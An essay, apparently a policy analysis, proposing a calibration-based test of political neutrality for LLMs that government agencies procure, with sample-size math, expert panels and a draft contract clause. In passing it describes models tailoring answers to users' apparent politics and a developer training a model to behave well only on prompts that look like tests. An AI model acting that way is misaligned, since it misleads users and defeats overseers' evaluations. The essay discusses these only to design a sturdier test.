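ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, already works this way. According to the research group Epoch AI, its questions come from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as economic figures and armed conflicts. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) lists elections and public policy among its topics. Models now forecast well enough for the results to be informative. In July 2026, Forecasting Research's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported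 that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. But those entries could use extra tools and training, so they may do better than the product an agency buys.

Testers can sometimes use events that have already happened instead of waiting for new ones. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes such tests, in which a model may consult only documents published before the forecast date. An agency could test a new model immediately on events from the months since its training data ended.

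Observing later events can't settle whether a tariff caused a rise in employment, so claims about causes need a panel. Each team nominates three experts, who read the same evidence, state a probability independently, read each other's reasons and then revise. If the two teams' median estimates are then within 15 percentage points of each other, their average becomes the reference answer. Otherwise the tester leaves the claim out of the calibration score but can still use it to test label independence, which doesn't require a correct answer.

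Asking experts for probabilities should work better than asking for verdicts, because an expert can answer "60%" instead of having to choose between true and false. Wilde and colleagues' fact-checking experts reached a Krippendorff's α of 0.39 on whether claims were true, well below the 0.72 for neutrality. Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, experts could reasonably differ on whether "most states" openly criticise the UN Security Council's structure.

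### Asking the model

The tester asks the model about each claim in two separate conversations, once for a probability and once with an ordinary question that the model answers in prose. Readers from both parties then use the prose answer to estimate how likely the claim is.

The test should score prose as well as numbers, because a model can give a calibrated number and still write a misleading answer. A model might put the probability of human-caused warming at 97% when asked for a number, but write "many scientists see a human role, though debate continues" when asked the ordinary way. If readers of that sentence estimate the probability at 65%, the answer has misled them. The tester should calculate the calibration gap for both the number and the prose, and give the prose more weight because it is what users ordinarily see. Readers' own beliefs will affect their estimates, so a separate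 group should read a one-line answer that states 97%, for comparison.

To test label independence, the tester attributes the same claim, with the same evidence, to a Democrat, a Republican and nobody. The tester should also vary the user's apparent politics, because Törnberg and Schimmel found that models adapt to it. For the same reason, nothing in the prompts should reveal that they come from a political audit.

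Value questions form a separate set. Readers on both sides rate how fairly each answer presents their position, and the tester counts how often an answer includes an unrequested verdict.

The tester should run all of this on the product as the agency has configured it, since a system prompt can change the answers. GSA's October clause requires contractors to provide guidance, documentation and technical capability when compliance depends on configuration, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

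### How many claims the test needs

A small test can't distinguish a real gap from luck. If the model's confidence is near p and the claims are independent, the number needed from each side is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ G².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real gap of size G four times out of five. With p = 0.8 and G = 0.05,

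n = 7.84 × 0.32 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,000.

| Model's typical confidence | Claims per side to detect a 5-point gap | Claims per side to detect a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,570 | 390 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 250 |
| 95% | 300 | 75 |

Related claims carry less information than independent ones. If claims come in groups of m and the errors within a group have correlation ρ, the tester must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten claims about each jobs report and a correlation of 0.2, a required sample of 1,000 grows to 2,800. ForecastBench sometimes asks the same question for several dates, so its questions aren't all independent.

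Showing that a model is neutral takes more claims than showing that it is biased. A test that finds no gap may have been too small to detect one, so a model should pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and +5 points. Without this rule, a vendor could improve its chances of passing by running a smaller test. Under the rule, the test would need about 1,350 claims per side for a model with no gap to pass 80% of the time.

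Label independence takes much less data to test because the test compares each claim with itself. If the effect of swapping labels varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 200 claims are enough to detect an average shift of 2 points.

Most of the cost would come from the panels. If 30% of 2,700 claims needed six experts for 20 minutes each, at $150 an hour, the panels would cost about $243,000. That is a small expense for a large developer or for several agencies sharing one test, but a large one for a small reseller.

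### Two invented models

Suppose a tester collects 1,350 claims from each side, and 70% of side A's claims and 50% of side B's are true. The tester gives two invented models this test and a simpler one, which a model passes if at least 90% of its answers present both sides.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that present both sides | 98% | 61% |
| Average confidence in side A's claims | 60% | 71% |
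| Average confidence in side B's claims | 60% | 50% |
| Calibration gap (95% interval) | −20 points (−24 to −16) | +1 point (−1 to +3) |
| Average shift when the label changes | 0 points | Less than 1 point |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Both-sides test | Pass | Fail |
| Calibration and label tests | Fail | Pass |

Model X assigns every claim a 60% probability and adds that views differ. Its answers don't change with the labels, and it agrees with both sides equally, but it underrates side A's claims by 10 points and overrates side B's by the same amount. An agency that used only the both-sides test would buy Model X over Model Y, which gives a direct answer when the evidence is lopsided and surveys the positions when it isn't.

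### How the test could go wrong

A team could nominate claims that make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to 1,000 of one side's claims, and 800 are true. Someone who knew the model's answers and the facts could nominate the 200 false claims and only 200 of the true ones, which would make the model look 30 points overconfident. The teams should therefore nominate claims before anyone sees the model's answers, and preferably before anyone knows the outcomes. A team that nominates its strongest claims doesn't distort the test. More of those claims will be true, but a calibrated model will also be more confident in them.

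Resolved claims are scarce. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* has only 287 questions across nine subjects, one of which is politics. Even if all 287 were political and split evenly between the sides, the test could not reliably detect a gap smaller than about 13 points. Agencies would do better to share one large test than to run many small ones. They could also combine results over several months, though a vendor may replace the model in the meantime.

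The panels are the weakest part of the design. A party could nominate loyalists who give human-caused warming a 5% probability. The two sides' estimates would then be more than 15 points apart, so the claim would drop out of the calibration score. Either party could remove the lopsided questions that matter most this way.

The tester can make this harder by mixing in claims from the same field that new data will soon settle, such as next year's global temperature. The tester would then stop counting the estimates of experts who do worse on these claims than someone who always answers "50%". As a related safeguard, Goldfarb and colleagues require candidates to work through pre-scored and ambiguous cases before they join a panel. Neither method will catch an expert who is accurate about temperatures but refuses to accept their cause. The tester should therefore publish every dropped claim with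 both sides' estimates, so readers can see who disagreed and by how much.

Replacing the experts with an ordinary AI judge would not solve the problem. When Goldfarb and colleagues had Claude write its own rules for judging sources, it agreed with experts barely more often than chance about which sources were bad. When they built in the experts' standards, agreement rose from 0.03 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An AI judge of factual claims might also need standards from experts.

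### Secret or published questions

Developers can train a model to pass any test they can see, so Goldfarb and colleagues keep their questions secret. They aim to reuse about 65% of the questions in each round, so that results are comparable across rounds, and replace the rest.

A vendor can't check whether a government test is fair if the questions are secret. BSA asked for public benchmarks, advance notice of tests, and a limit on how often agencies run them. It also pointed out that other OMB guidance tells agencies to let vendors do their own testing where appropriate.

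Forecasting questions largely avoid this dilemma. The tester can publish them in advance, since no developer can train a model on an answer that doesn't exist yet. Only the panel questions need to stay secret, and only until the test is over. Before the test, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the panel questions, which is a short code calculated from the file that contains them. After the test, the tester releases the questions, and anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that nobody changed them after seeing the results. The tester then writes new questions.

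A developer could still game published forecasts by training a model to give careful probabilities when a prompt looks like a forecasting question and to hedge everywhere else. Scoring the model's ordinary prose would catch this, as long as the prompts resemble what people really ask.

### What the current rules allow

An agency could ask for most of these results today, because OMB's memorandum lets it request bias evaluations and honesty benchmarks, and calibration by political side fits those categories. Under a footnote in the memorandum, agencies can also use such disclosures to compare offers if the solicitation lists them as an evaluation factor. An agency could therefore give credit for a small calibration gap without setting a pass mark.

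The government could also run the test itself, since GSA's October clause reserves its right to assess models. Will reports that contractors must disclose changes in bias or truthfulness, and both sides could use the calibration gap to measure those changes. They could agree, for instance, that a change of more than 5 points in the gap is material.

Neither document requires such a test or protects a vendor that passes one. An agency could add both to a contract in three sentences:

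> The Contractor shall use reasonable efforts to ensure that the LLM answers factual questions with the confidence that the available evidence supports, regardless of which political party or group makes a claim, and that on questions of value it represents the main positions fairly and gives no verdict unless the user requests one. Before award and each year after that, the Contractor shall provide the results of an independent evaluation of the LLM's calibration error on factual claims associated with each major party, with 95 percent confidence intervals. An answer that meets this standard does not violate any neutrality requirement of this contract merely because it agrees with one party or displeases another.

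"Reasonable efforts" matches GSA's wording. A reseller could submit an evaluation of the underlying model instead of paying for its own, as long as it also tests any changes it has made. The last sentence removes much of the reason to hedge. That sentence would matter most at the Energy Department, whose own clause forbids a model from disfavouring any viewpoint. It can't override the executive order, but it would put the agency's interpretation in writing before a dispute arises.

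### Whether an administration would accept the test

An administration may see little reason to adopt a test whose results it might dislike, especially when GSA's clause already lets it suspend a model at any time. But the current administration has some reason to expect results it would like. Wilde and colleagues looked at answers that failed on neutrality and leaned clearly to one side. GPT-5.5's leaned left 15.5 times as often as right, Claude's 12.7 times and Gemini's 4.9 times, while Grok's leaned right 4.2 times as often as left. Officials who think models underrate conservative claims could nominate those claims for the test. If the officials were right, the test would measure how much the models underrate the claims, and a vendor would find that measurement much harder to dismiss than a list of answers that annoyed officials.

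Any administration also has to consider that its successor will inherit its contract terms. Either party can use a vague ban on ideological content to its advantage, but a test with claims and experts from both sides is harder to use against one of them. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that requirements should make sense to contractors and "the relatively educated public". A calibration gap is easier to explain to both groups than "unsolicited ideological content".

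These arguments won't persuade officials who want a particular answer whatever the evidence shows. But a trade association, a university or a group of vendors could run the test without those officials' consent, and vendors could submit the results under Vought's memorandum as their own bias evaluation. An agency could still cancel the contract, but there would be evidence on file that the model treated both sides' claims alike.
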